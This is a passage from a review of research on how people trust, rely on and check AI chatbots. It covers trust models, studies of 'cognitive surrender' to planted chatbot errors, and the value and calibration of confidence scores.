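The survey also does not show that anyone's trust was calibrated. One participant trusted ChatGPT's information 100% when a mistake would not matter, and 70–80% when it had to be correct. Higher stakes are a good reason to check more often, but ChatGPT is not more accurate just because a question is trivial. Testing whether participants' trust matched ChatGPT's capability would have required knowing how often it was right.

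Ryser and colleagues acknowledge several cases that their model does not fit. It applies only to users who know about hallucinations, and 14% of participants could not say whether they had ever encountered one. A user who knows little about a subject and senses nothing wrong has no failure to evaluate, so misplaced trust can persist. Some people with doubts avoided LLMs entirely or for certain purposes, partly because they wanted to think for themselves. Others said they always verified outputs, yet admitted relying uncritically on summaries. A few participants lost trust when they read the survey's example of a hallucination, so the survey changed some of the attitudes it was meant to record. The researchers call for studies that follow users over time, including through software updates.

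### Cues in the interface

While Lee and See's model starts with what people know about a machine, *The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008) starts with what they can see and do on the screen. It was written about websites and other digital media, and it extends Chaiken's idea that people judge messages by simple rules, adding rules that the technology brings to mind.

The model is a chain. An "affordance" is something a technology allows a person to do. It gives the person a cue, the cue triggers a rule of thumb, and the rule leads to a judgment of how good and how credible the content is. MAIN stands for four kinds of affordance, which apply to chatbots roughly as follows:

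| Affordance | Possible cue in a chatbot | Rule it might trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Modality (text, sound, images) | The answer comes with a picture | What I can see is more believable than what I read |
| Agency (who or what seems to be the source) | A computer wrote the answer | Machines are objective |
| Interactivity | The reply takes up what I said earlier | This answer fits my case |
| Navigability | There are links under the answer | I could check this, so it is probably sound |

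In one experiment that Sundar describes, people rated the same online news stories as better when they thought a computer, rather than news editors, had selected them. He expected a humanlike interface to weaken this "machine heuristic" and to trigger another, in which people treat the computer as a social being. A chatbot could plausibly trigger either heuristic.

Sundar's MAIN model includes dozens of rules, many of which can raise or lower credibility depending on the situation. A novel feature, for example, might seem impressive or gimmicky. A researcher could therefore explain almost any result afterwards by choosing a suitable rule, so the model works better as a list of things to test than as a source of firm predictions.

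MAIN also describes how people judge credibility without comparing their judgments with the system's actual quality. Q. Vera Liao and Sundar (2022) filled that gap in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* with a model called MATCH, which runs from how trustworthy an AI system is, to how the interface communicates this through cues, to how people process those cues. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) applies MATCH to the code-suggestion tool GitHub Copilot. The paper also relates the model to Lee and Moray's older categories by pairing performance with ability, process with integrity, and purpose with benevolence.

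A designer can use MATCH to ask whether a cue varies with the quality of the answer. If links appear under every reply, whether or not they support it, their presence doesn't help the tenant spot the wrong replies.

In *Chat but Verify*, Mengqi Liao and Sundar (2026) tested a successor to these models on 477 people, using an AI assistant that gave out misinformation. Participants trusted a more conversational version more, apparently because they were less inclined to see it as mechanical and incapable of judgment. Those who acted on a verification feature found the information less credible, which was an improvement because the information was false. But the study had no true answers for comparison, so it does not show whether the feature helps people tell true from false or makes them doubt everything.

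### When trust and reliance separate

Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students in computer science for about an hour each. The students compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering, some deliberately wrong, first without labels and then with true or swapped ones. They said they trusted teaching assistants and instructors more than AI, but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent or being a nuisance. They thought AI was prone to hallucination and weak at mathematics, but they used it more because it was available at 2 a.m. and nobody would judge them.

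Pal and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance may operate independently. Eight interviews cannot establish that, especially since the researchers relied on students' stated preferences and did not observe them studying. The pattern also fits Lee and See's model quite well, since other factors can always intervene between trust and reliance. But the alternative to relying on the machine has changed. An operator who distrusted the pump could run it by hand, while a student who distrusts a chatbot may have to wake someone up or reveal what she doesn't know, and improving her trust calibration would not change that.

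*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) examined whether people who trust chatbots more check them less. Of 153 users, two-thirds of whom used a chatbot daily, 67.3% agreed that they double-check its information before acting on it, but only 36.6% agreed that they generally trust its answers. The correlation between the two ratings was .01, with a 95% interval from −.15 to .17. One participant reported usually trusting the chatbot but always checking. Pyae concludes that checking is a routine, like proofreading, that people can keep up without distrusting the chatbot.

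The milk-plant operators, by contrast, monitored automation less the more they trusted it. The two findings may conflict less than they appear to. Pyae measured trust and checking with one question each, and noise in such measures tends to hide a relationship. Removing five people who had given the same rating to every item changed the correlation to −.12, which is compatible with zero but also with a modest tendency to check less as trust rises. The survey also compared people with one another. Someone who checks often and finds few errors has good reason to trust the chatbot, which could mask a tendency for each person to skip the check when an answer seems trustworthy. Most participants were young students in technical subjects, and they all reported their own checking.

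A second result is hard to reconcile with models in which people either accept an answer or reject it. Three-quarters of the users often asked the chatbot to rephrase, shorten or improve its answers, which is neither acceptance nor rejection. Those who did so more were more satisfied (r = .48), while double-checking had a much weaker link with satisfaction (r = .21). Users rated their satisfaction at 4.2 out of 5 on average but their sense of control at only 3.3. Someone who asks for three revisions may feel that she has examined the answer when she has only improved its style.

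*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking) from verification and reliance. Only two of the 18 studies it tabulates examined scepticism. When an intervention reduces reliance, researchers often can't tell whether users found the error or became warier in general.

### What people type next

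*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message. The pairs came from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that users had shared publicly, and WildChat, whose users had agreed to contribute their ChatGPT conversations. The ShareChat part also covered Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. The data end in 2025, so newer models have since replaced many of those involved.

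An LLM labelled the users' messages. In 368,644 pairs of answer and reply, the answer contained a claim or recommendation that someone could check. In 28.7% of these, the user visibly checked the answer (asked for a source, an explanation or a confirmation) or challenged it (disputed it or offered a correction). A human reviewer agreed with 89% of a sample of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" ones, but nobody measured how many cases the LLM missed.

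Many of the answers sounded as if they had sources. In the same pairs, 31.9% of answers used attribution language, such as a reference to research or experts, while 1.33% contained a URL. This ratio of 24 to 1 is probably too high, because about a third of the attribution phrases in a small audit were false detections, and correcting for them gives about 16 to 1. The saved records may also omit links that users saw on the screen, since the ChatGPT and Gemini exports had no separate field for sources. The figures are therefore better evidence that answers often invoke authority without a link in the text than that users saw no links.

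The features of an answer did not predict well what the user did next. The conversation's topic, purpose and stage together predicted it a little better, but still not well. Expressions of uncertainty were slightly more associated with checking than with challenging, and the difference was clearer in technical help.

Questioning was also concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users checked or challenged answers at least 70% of the time. Such conversations made up 14.0% of technical-help conversations and 5.2% of writing conversations. Users were 24.6 percentage points more likely to challenge an answer if they had challenged the previous one than if they had accepted it. When Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of exchanges within each conversation, 18.3 points of that difference remained, so most of it reflected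 differences between conversations rather than the effect of one challenge on the next.

Transcripts omit much of what matters for reliance, such as whether the user opened another tab, rang a nurse or acted on the answer. Users who read the reply and left are missing from these pairs because they sent no next message to label. "Are you sure?" counts as checking, although the user is only asking the system that produced the claim.

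Biswas and Lin also did not establish which answers were correct. If 10 of 100 answers were wrong, a user who questioned 29 might have picked all 10 wrong ones and 19 right ones, or 29 right ones and none of the wrong. The scrutiny rate would be 29% in both cases, so we cannot tell from the observed 28.7% whether people question chatbots too little, too much or about the right amount.

### What survives of the older models

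Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance still holds and is more useful with chatbots. Lee and Moray's comparison between trust and self-confidence needs to be broadened, because people can also turn to search engines, friends and professionals instead of a chatbot.

The counting models need a correction for missed errors. Suppose a chatbot is right a share r of the time, and a user notices a share d of its errors and counts the rest as successes. If she gives successes and failures equal weight, her trust settles at

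1 − (1 − r)d

If a chatbot is right 80% of the time and a user notices half its errors, her trust settles at 0.90, which is too high. Giving failures extra weight made trust too low in Guo and Yang's model, but here it can help. If she counts each failure she notices twice, her trust settles at 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 2 × 0.10), or about 0.82. Overweighting the errors she notices nearly makes up for the ones she misses, but she still can't tell which of the remaining answers are wrong.

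Calibration still makes sense for a defined kind of question with a known answer, such as the doses a particular chatbot gives for a particular drug. It makes much less sense for "ChatGPT" as a whole, because accuracy depends on who asks what, how they ask it and which model replies. Yet Ventura and colleagues observe that much research still measures trust with a single overall self-report. Learning that the chatbot is weak on hard questions would help the tenant more than any change in her overall trust, provided she can recognise a hard question when she asks one.

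## Do people stop thinking when a chatbot can answer?

Dual-process theories assume that people work problems out in their own heads, using intuition (System 1) and deliberation (System 2). In January 2026, Shaw and Nave of the Wharton School argued that chatbots undermine this assumption, because users can now get a finished answer that neither system produced. Their Tri-System Theory keeps both systems and adds System 3, which is reasoning done by software. They describe System 3 as external, automated, data-driven, and dynamic, meaning that it responds to what the user does.

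The theory lays out several routes from a question to an answer. Here they are for someone facing the bat-and-ball problem:

| Route | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition | System 1 supplies the answer | She says 10 cents |
| Deliberation | A conflict or doubt brings in System 2 | She notices that the total would be $1.20 and works out 5 cents |
| Offloading | System 2 stays active and System 3 does part of the work | She writes the equation and asks a chatbot to solve it |
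| Surrender | After little thought, she adopts System 3's answer unchecked | She reads the problem, asks the chatbot and types in its answer |
| Autopilot | She adopts System 3's answer with no thought of her own | She pastes in the problem unread and copies out the reply |
| Hybrid routes | System 3's answer leads back to her own thinking | She asks the chatbot, adds up the two prices and then accepts 5 cents |

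Shaw and Nave focus mainly on the difference between cognitive offloading and cognitive surrender. Offloading means handing over a defined task, as with a calculator, while keeping control of the reasoning. In surrender, a person adopts an AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny. Shaw and Nave expect this especially when people are hurried, know little about the subject, trust AI or want to avoid effort.

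### A chatbot with planted errors

They tested the theory in three experiments with 1,372 participants. Each participant answered seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Those with access to a chatbot could use it as much or as little as they liked. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, and hidden prompts made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. The experiments therefore tested how people responded to the chatbot's errors, not GPT-4o itself.

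In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult the chatbot. People working alone got 45.8% of the problems right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. Participants who consulted it followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Access also raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%. Participants who happened to face more wrong answers were not reliably less confident.

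The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per problem. They consulted the chatbot slightly less often than the others (49.9% of the time, compared with 53.9%) and followed its wrong answers at about the same rate (72.3%, compared with 74.6%), although Shaw and Nave had expected them to rely on it more. The deadline mostly made them less accurate, with or without help. A correct chatbot could more than make up for this. Hurried participants got 32.6% of problems right when they had to solve them alone, but those who used the chatbot at least twice got 71.3% right when it was correct.

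In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every problem whether they had been right. When they consulted the chatbot, they overrode 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, though they still followed more than half. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92.2%, compared with 87.6%). These rates imply that participants got better at telling right answers from wrong ones (d′ rose from about 0.3 to 1.2) and did not just become more suspicious. Because Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

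### What the 80% figure leaves out

The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reported that people "accept wrong AI answers 80% of the time". But as Shaw explained in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, the figure is conditional on using the chat. Participants consulted the chatbot on only 52.8% of the problems for which it had a wrong answer. They therefore followed a wrong answer on

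0.528 × 0.798 = 0.42

or about 42% of those problems.

Even 42% overstates the harm, because the chatbot's wrong answers were ones that people often give anyway. Participants working alone got 54.2% of the problems wrong. Having a wrong chatbot available lowered accuracy by 14.3 points, which is about a third of 42. In roughly two-thirds of the cases where participants followed a wrong answer, then, they would probably have been wrong without it. (This is a comparison between groups, so it can't show which particular answers changed.)

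The chatbot also helped more when it was right than it hurt when it was wrong. If right and wrong answers were about equally common, participants with access averaged (71.0 + 31.5) ÷ 2, or about 51%, which is higher than the 45.8% of people working alone. Shaw and Nave report the averages directly for the later experiments:

| Condition | Alone | With the chatbot | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
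| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | about 51% | about +5 |
| Experiment 2, no deadline | 46.9% | 51.9% | +5.0 |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 38.9% | +6.3 |
| Experiment 3, no incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 49.6% | +7.2 |
| Experiment 3, incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% | −0.9 |

In experiments 2 and 3, accuracy without the chatbot was measured on only one problem per participant, so that figure is less certain. Still, a chatbot that was wrong about half the time raised overall accuracy in most conditions and did not lower it much in any. The gain disappeared in the group with incentives and feedback, probably because those participants did well alone and had more right answers to lose.

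Real chatbots are rarely wrong half the time on puzzles like these. If participants in the first experiment had behaved the same way regardless of the chatbot's accuracy, access to it would have raised their scores as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. With a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, they would have scored about 69%, while someone who copied every answer would have scored 95%. On easy puzzles with a good chatbot, failing to consult it may reduce people's accuracy more than failing to check its answers.

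Given this arithmetic, the experiments are not evidence that access to a chatbot makes people worse at solving problems overall. Unchecked answers can still be unsafe, since a 5% error rate would be alarming for drug doses.

### Surrender or reasonable deference?

Someone who knows that chatbots usually solve such puzzles has good reason to accept their answers. Participants in the control conditions earned no bonus for being right, so they had little to gain by checking. If people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, many of these participants should have accepted the chatbot's answer without checking it.

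Shaw and Nave partly agree. They write that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and that deferring to a statistically better system may even be optimal. They worry that users may not know when or why they have deferred. That concern is reasonable, but a high rate of following the system is not in itself evidence of a mistake.

Shaw and Nave also designed the third experiment partly to address this objection. If participants deferred because they thought the chatbot was accurate, feedback on its errors should have weakened their deference. It did, but participants were still much more accurate when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave take this as a sign that surrender persists.

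However, seven problems may be too few to overturn a strong expectation. Suppose a participant begins as if she had already seen a chatbot answer nine puzzles correctly and one incorrectly. She then sees three right answers and three wrong ones. She should now expect it to be right 12 times out of 16, or 75% of the time. That is still better than the 64.2% that participants with incentives and feedback scored on their own, so she should keep following the chatbot unless she can spot the error herself.

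#### When the advice is nearly always wrong

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tried to rule out reasonable deference by using questions that their chatbot, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian cartoon, and could always decline to answer. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered the questions correctly, though all those the researchers tried failed on the hardest.

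In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could ask the chatbot. In a later experiment, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. Access to AI cut the share who declined from 21% to 2% and the share who were right from 33% to 17%, while average confidence rose from 37.7 to 73.5 out of 100. People also almost never declined to answer when the advice appeared automatically.

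Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the tool was unreliable, but the participants did not know that. With those stakes, answering is better on average than not answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. People who were about 74% confident were therefore right to answer, by their own estimates. The people without AI were the ones who behaved oddly, since they answered 79% of the time with an average confidence below 40%.

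So the mistake seems to lie mainly in what people believed about the chatbot. Few users would guess that a model trained on text is weak on details that hardly anyone has written about. In Lee and See's terms, their trust lacked functional specificity. The result is still worrying, because "I don't know" often leads people to look something up or ask someone, and a fluent wrong answer removes that reason to check.

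#### After four errors in a row

If people defer to chatbots because they expect them to be accurate, they should rely on them heavily at first and less as they see errors. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found roughly this pattern, but only when people learned the correct answers. With feedback, participants adopted a consistently helpful model's position 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful model's position 21% of the time. Without feedback, they adopted the helpful model's position 38% of the time and the unhelpful model's 48%.

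Jones and colleagues' first experiment is harder to explain as deference. GPT-4.5 argued for an assigned answer in five conversations with each of 123 students, who received feedback after each conversation. For one group, it was wrong in the first four. In the fifth, it argued against the student's own answer on a question the student felt unsure about, and students still switched 61% of the time. Jones and colleagues estimate that students this unsure would switch about 40% of the time by chance.

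After the adviser's four errors, these students rated how often it had said something wrong at an average of 5.6 out of 7. They apparently knew it had a poor record and found its arguments convincing anyway. They also didn't accept its answers at a glance, since the conversations averaged about six messages. Unlike most chatbots, the model had instructions to be as persuasive as possible, but the result suggests that people can follow bad advice without being lazy or trusting the adviser's record.

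### What final answers can't reveal

Shaw and Nave define surrender by how little a person scrutinises an answer, but they measure it by the answer the person gives. When a participant consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they counted repeating its error as surrender (73.2% of cases) and overriding it with the correct answer as offloading (19.7%). In the other 7.1%, participants rejected the chatbot's answer but were still wrong.

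Under this rule, someone who struggled with the bat-and-ball problem for three minutes and reasoned her way to the wrong answer of 10 cents counts as having surrendered. If she had ignored the chatbot's reply and solved the problem in her head, she would count as having offloaded, although she had delegated nothing. The rule also leaves out people who copied a correct answer without reading it, even though they fit the definition of surrender.

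Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, also argue that researchers can't tell rational reliance from blind compliance by looking at outcomes. They recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting of 77 people who used GPT-4 for three tasks: ranking items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarising a scientific article, and planning a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had planted plausible errors in GPT-4's replies. They divided the recordings into windows of 10 to 60 seconds, used software to group similar sequences, and checked how the groups related to the amount of misinformation that ended up in people's work.

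| Behaviour | High overreliance | Low overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Copying (trip) | Five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | One to three times a minute, sometimes with edits afterwards |
| Starting (article and trip) | No distinctive pattern | Reads the task before turning to the chatbot |
| Consulting (ranking) | Returns to the chatbot for each item | Reads its reply, then ranks several items independently |
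| Editing (article) | Scrolls quickly and moves large blocks of text | Goes to particular words and changes them |
| Hesitating (ranking) | Pauses, questions the chatbot, then accepts its answer | Does not appear |

Liu and colleagues interpret frequent copying as System 1 and careful editing as System 2, but acknowledge that they did not directly measure what participants were thinking. The link between copying and errors is also partly mechanical, because a traveller who pastes in whole paragraphs will carry over more planted errors than one who pastes a sentence, even if both read equally carefully. The 15-minute limit on each task also gave everyone a reason to work quickly.

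The hesitation pattern is more informative, although it comes from only nine people. They noticed that something was wrong, which dual-process theorists expect to trigger deliberation. One asked the chatbot, "But there is no air on the moon?" Another described explaining their disagreement to it, "and it convinced me". Because GPT-4 had instructions to defend its false ranking, these users were checking the answer with the source of the error. Urging them to think harder might not have helped, but a search engine might have.

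#### Thinking at work

Researchers can use surveys to ask about thinking that logs don't record. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI tools at least weekly, nearly all of them ChatGPT users, for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, and collected 936 examples of how they used AI at work. (Hao-Ping Lee of Carnegie Mellon University, who wrote the paper with researchers at Microsoft, is not the John Lee of the milk-plant experiments.) Participants said they had thought critically in 59% of the examples.

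Participants gave many concrete accounts of checking AI output. A teacher making a picture about hand-washing noticed that it had no soap dispensers and rewrote her prompt. A job-seeker looked up the companies a chatbot had listed and found that one had no matching vacancy. Comparing the output with outside sources or their own knowledge was described by 114 people, and 23 said they checked the sources it cited. Lee and colleagues describe a shift from doing a task to overseeing it, with less work on gathering information and writing and more on verifying.

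People who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task were less likely to report critical thinking, and people who were more confident in their own ability were more likely to report it. Lee and Moray found a similar balance between trust and self-confidence in operators of the milk plant. But the correlation doesn't show that confidence in AI causes carelessness. A worker who asks ChatGPT to shorten a routine email may be confident in it and think little about the result because it does that task well.

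The 59% figure is also uncertain. The survey began with examples of critical thinking, such as checking the tone of an email, to help people recognise it in their own work, which may have encouraged them to report more of it. On the other hand, Lee and colleagues point out that someone who uses a reply unchanged may have judged it carefully first.

### Confidence in the answer and confidence in oneself

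The 11.7-point rise in confidence in Shaw and Nave's first experiment was partly justified, since access to the chatbot also raised average accuracy. If a confidence rating is roughly the share of answers that a person expects to get right, people working alone were overconfident by about 19.5 points (65.3 minus 45.8). People with the chatbot were overconfident by about 26 (77.0 minus 51), so the chatbot widened the gap by about 6 points. In the third experiment, where participants rated each answer, they were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been set to be right or wrong. But the answers they felt surer of were still more likely to be correct.

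Such ratings don't distinguish people's confidence in themselves from their confidence in the chatbot. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked about each separately. Their participants planned events such as a camping trip or an office retreat and could use prewritten GPT-4 advice that the researchers had edited to leave out an important step.

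In the first of two studies, 200 people could choose whether to see an AI's advice, and they asked for it 81% of the time. People asked more often if they were more confident in the AI and less often if they were more confident in themselves. Afterwards, self-confidence rose more among people who had declined the advice. Managing alone may have made them more confident, or they may have differed from the others to begin with.

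The second study randomly assigned 300 people to plan with AI advice or alone. The advice raised people's confidence in the AI. Average self-confidence after the task did not differ between the groups once the researchers accounted for self-confidence beforehand (p = .999). But advice weakened the link between self-confidence before and after the task, so it seems to have raised the self-confidence of people who began unsure and slightly lowered that of people who began sure, compared with planning alone. These results support a narrower claim than Colombatto and colleagues' conclusion that advice raised people's self-confidence.

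Neither effect lasted. When everyone planned a final event without help, people who had seen advice earlier were no more confident in themselves or in the AI than those who hadn't. This result is mildly reassuring about short exposures, but we can't infer the effects of a year of daily use from two pieces of advice in one session.

People who had the advice wrote more complete plans, covering 55.5% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 43.5% for people working alone. But they included only 17.9% of the steps that the researchers had removed from the advice, while people working alone included 24.7%. Seeing a long list seems to have made people less likely to ask what was missing. Experiments that count only false statements can easily miss these omissions.

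### Is a third system needed?

Shaw and Nave find that people are more accurate when the chatbot is right than when it is wrong, and they call this gap the "behavioral signature" of surrender. But any useful adviser would produce such a gap. Suppose a student asks a friend who is very good at mathematics about every puzzle and accepts every answer. The student will be right exactly when the friend is, which is the largest gap possible. The gap measures how much advice affects people's answers, not how much they think before accepting it.

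Older theories can also explain most of the results. People weigh effort against its benefits, treat confident prose as a sign of knowledge, and bring expectations from earlier use. Calling the chatbot a third system adds little to these explanations, and it groups a tool that people consult with their own mental processes. The new theory also has the problems of the two-system view, which Shaw and Nave themselves describe as simplistic. Their three experiments can't separate surrender from autopilot, for example, because both end with the same typed answer.

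People may still respond to AI differently than to another person. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, LLM advisers persuaded participants 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. Participants may defer more to machines than to people, or LLMs may simply argue better than the average volunteer. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to give people identical arguments and change only whether they are labeled as coming from an AI or a human.

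The distinction between offloading and surrender is more useful than the third system. Who did the reasoning hardly matters to someone who only needs a correct answer, but it matters a great deal to a student. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and the knowledge they built from them. The paper contrasts this with calculators and search engines, which made people more efficient without such a decline, and interprets the loss as population-wide surrender. A fall in what students remember can't show how they read each answer. But the accuracy figures from Shaw and Nave's experiments wouldn't capture this loss, and even a chatbot that was always right could cause it.

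## Do confidence scores and highlighted text help?

Before today's chatbots existed, human-factors researchers tested pilots with confidence displays, meaning any part of an interface that shows how likely an output is to be right. The pilots flew simulated approaches in icing conditions with software that helped them recognise ice and respond to it. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* reports that accurate information from the software helped, but pilots given wrong information did worse than those who had no software. The drop in performance was particularly large when the software gave commands.

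McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave an icing aid to 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw continually updated information about its current confidence. The pilots who saw the updates stalled less often, estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. The last result may matter most, because seeing how the aircraft responds gives a pilot evidence independent of the aid.

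*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found more mixed results for confidence scores on individual pieces of AI advice. The scores improved people's trust calibration, since people followed the AI more when its confidence was high and less when it was low. But the scores didn't make people and the AI together more accurate. People working alone were right about 65% of the time and the AI about 75%, and the AI did better than they did at every level of confidence, so people could tell which of its answers were less reliable but had no better answers of their own.

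Later experiments have mostly examined what happens when the scores are misleading, and whether it helps to score individual words or steps of an answer.

### When can a score raise accuracy?

A score sorts answers into groups. It can improve on accepting everything only if, in at least one group, the user does better than the AI. For two groups, the best accuracy a user can reach is

accuracy = s₁ × max(a₁, h₁) + s₂ × max(a₂, h₂)

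where s is the share of answers in each group, a is the AI's accuracy there, h is the user's own accuracy there, and "max" means the higher of the two.

Suppose a user is right 60% of the time by herself, and a chatbot labels half its answers "high confidence" and half "low confidence". She accepts the first half and works out the second half herself. Whether this helps depends on how often the chatbot is right in each group:

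| AI's accuracy (high label / low label) | She accepts everything | She obeys the labels |
|---|---|---|
| 95% / 45% | 70% | 77.5% |
| 70% / 70% | 70% | 65% |
| 95% / 65% | 80% | 77.5% |

In the first row, the labels separate good answers from bad ones, and she gains 7.5 points. In the second, the chatbot is just as accurate overall, but the labels are uninformative, so she loses 5 points by following them. The third row resembles the situation of Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's participants. The labels are informative, but even the low-confidence answers are better than hers. If she understands this, she accepts every answer and the labels make no difference. If the word "low" leads her to reject those answers, she loses 2.5 points.

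The example optimistically assumes that she is equally good at both groups of questions. Questions that are hard for a chatbot are often hard for people too. If she is right 75% of the time on the high-confidence questions and 45% on the low-confidence ones, she still averages 60%, but the gain in the first row disappears.

A score helps someone much more if she can look things up. Suppose she is right 90% of the time when she checks a reliable source. In the third row, she could accept the high-confidence answers and check only the others, for an accuracy of (95 + 90) ÷ 2, or 92.5%. Accepting everything would give 80%, and checking everything would give 90% with twice as many checks.

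None of this requires the chatbot's scores to be well calibrated. A chatbot that is right 70% of the time and attaches "70%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated on average, but its scores don't help a user tell which answers are more likely to be right. Even though labels of "99%" and "90%" for the two groups in the first row would be badly overconfident, a user who knew what they meant could use them to tell the groups apart. A user who took "90%" at face value would accept everything and gain nothing.

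### Where the number comes from

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, describe three common ways to get a confidence score from a language model.

One uses the probability that the model assigns to each token (a word or a piece of one) as it generates text. A word such as "uncertainty" may take three tokens ("un", "certain" and "ty"). Villavicencio and colleagues average the logarithms of the token probabilities and convert the result back:

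uncertainty of a word = 1 − exp(average log probability of its tokens)

If the three probabilities were 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, their logarithms would average −0.34, which converts back to 0.71, so the word's uncertainty would be 29%.

This figure measures how predictable the wording was, not whether the claim is true. A chatbot might begin a sentence about a dose with "Take", "The" or "Adults", so each word would have a fairly low probability even if the model always gave the same correct dose. A widespread misconception, though, can be very predictable.

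Developers can also prompt the model to output a confidence percentage. This requires little extra computation and works for an answer of any length. But the model generates the percentage in the same way as the rest of its text, and nothing guarantees that it will match how often the model's answers are correct.

A third method compares repeated answers. If a chatbot answers a question about a dose ten times and gives 20 mg in eight of the replies, the confidence score for 20 mg is 80%. The software has to treat "20 mg" and "twenty milligrams" as the same answer, and the developer pays for ten answers instead of one. The method also can't detect an error that the model makes every time.

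The three methods measure different things, so they can produce different numbers for the same answer. A user who sees "85% confident" can't tell which method produced it. One participant in Villavicencio and colleagues' study complained that they didn't understand how the system had determined its certainty.

### How well calibrated are current models?

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the confidence that leading models stated in their answers to a private set of multiple-choice questions. It used the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. A right answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01, and a wrong one scores 0.81. Lower scores are better. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 0.103, and was underconfident on all four types of question. Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367, and its stated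 probabilities clustered near 25% or between 80% and 100%. Two models beat the benchmark's human tester. Larger models and those that reasoned for longer were generally better calibrated, but newer models were not always better than older ones.

The same Claude model looks much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions. Scale AI calculates each model's calibration error from the confidence the model states. In February 2026 figures from the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 34% of the time and had a calibration error of 46%. A model with the same accuracy would have about the same error if it stated 80% confidence in every answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an error of 50% and GPT-5 Pro 49%.

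Some of this error may come from the benchmark. An outside investigation suggested that around 30% of its answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, which would make a model that is confidently right look overconfident. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested. But the contrast probably isn't specific to one model, and it means that good calibration on ordinary questions is weak evidence of good calibration on the obscure questions where users most need help.

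Users need confidence scores to be calibrated, but also to separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested this on open conjectures in geometric analysis. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked 100 that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and estimated its probability of success on each. An audit removed 13, and the model tried to resolve the other 87. Its probabilities had an AUROC of 0.714, meaning that a randomly chosen problem it resolved would have a higher score than a randomly chosen one it failed to resolve about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for random scores. Such scores can help a mathematician decide what to try first, but they are far from reliable enough to trust for any single problem.

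### Scores that run too high or too low

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when confidence scores are wrong by a constant amount. They asked 126 people whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants answered, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence score, and could then change their own answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average score was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. People were right about 65% of the time without help.

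A second experiment, with another 126 people, added what Li and colleagues call trust calibration support. Participants read a statement that the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and learned the right answers during ten practice photographs. The table shows how often people adopted the AI's advice and how much their accuracy rose between first and final answers:

| AI's average score | Adopted advice, no support | Gain, no support | Adopted advice, with support | Gain, with support |
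|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 points | 44.9% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (matched) | 57.0% | 11.9 points | 58.8% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 points | 46.1% | 8.0 points |

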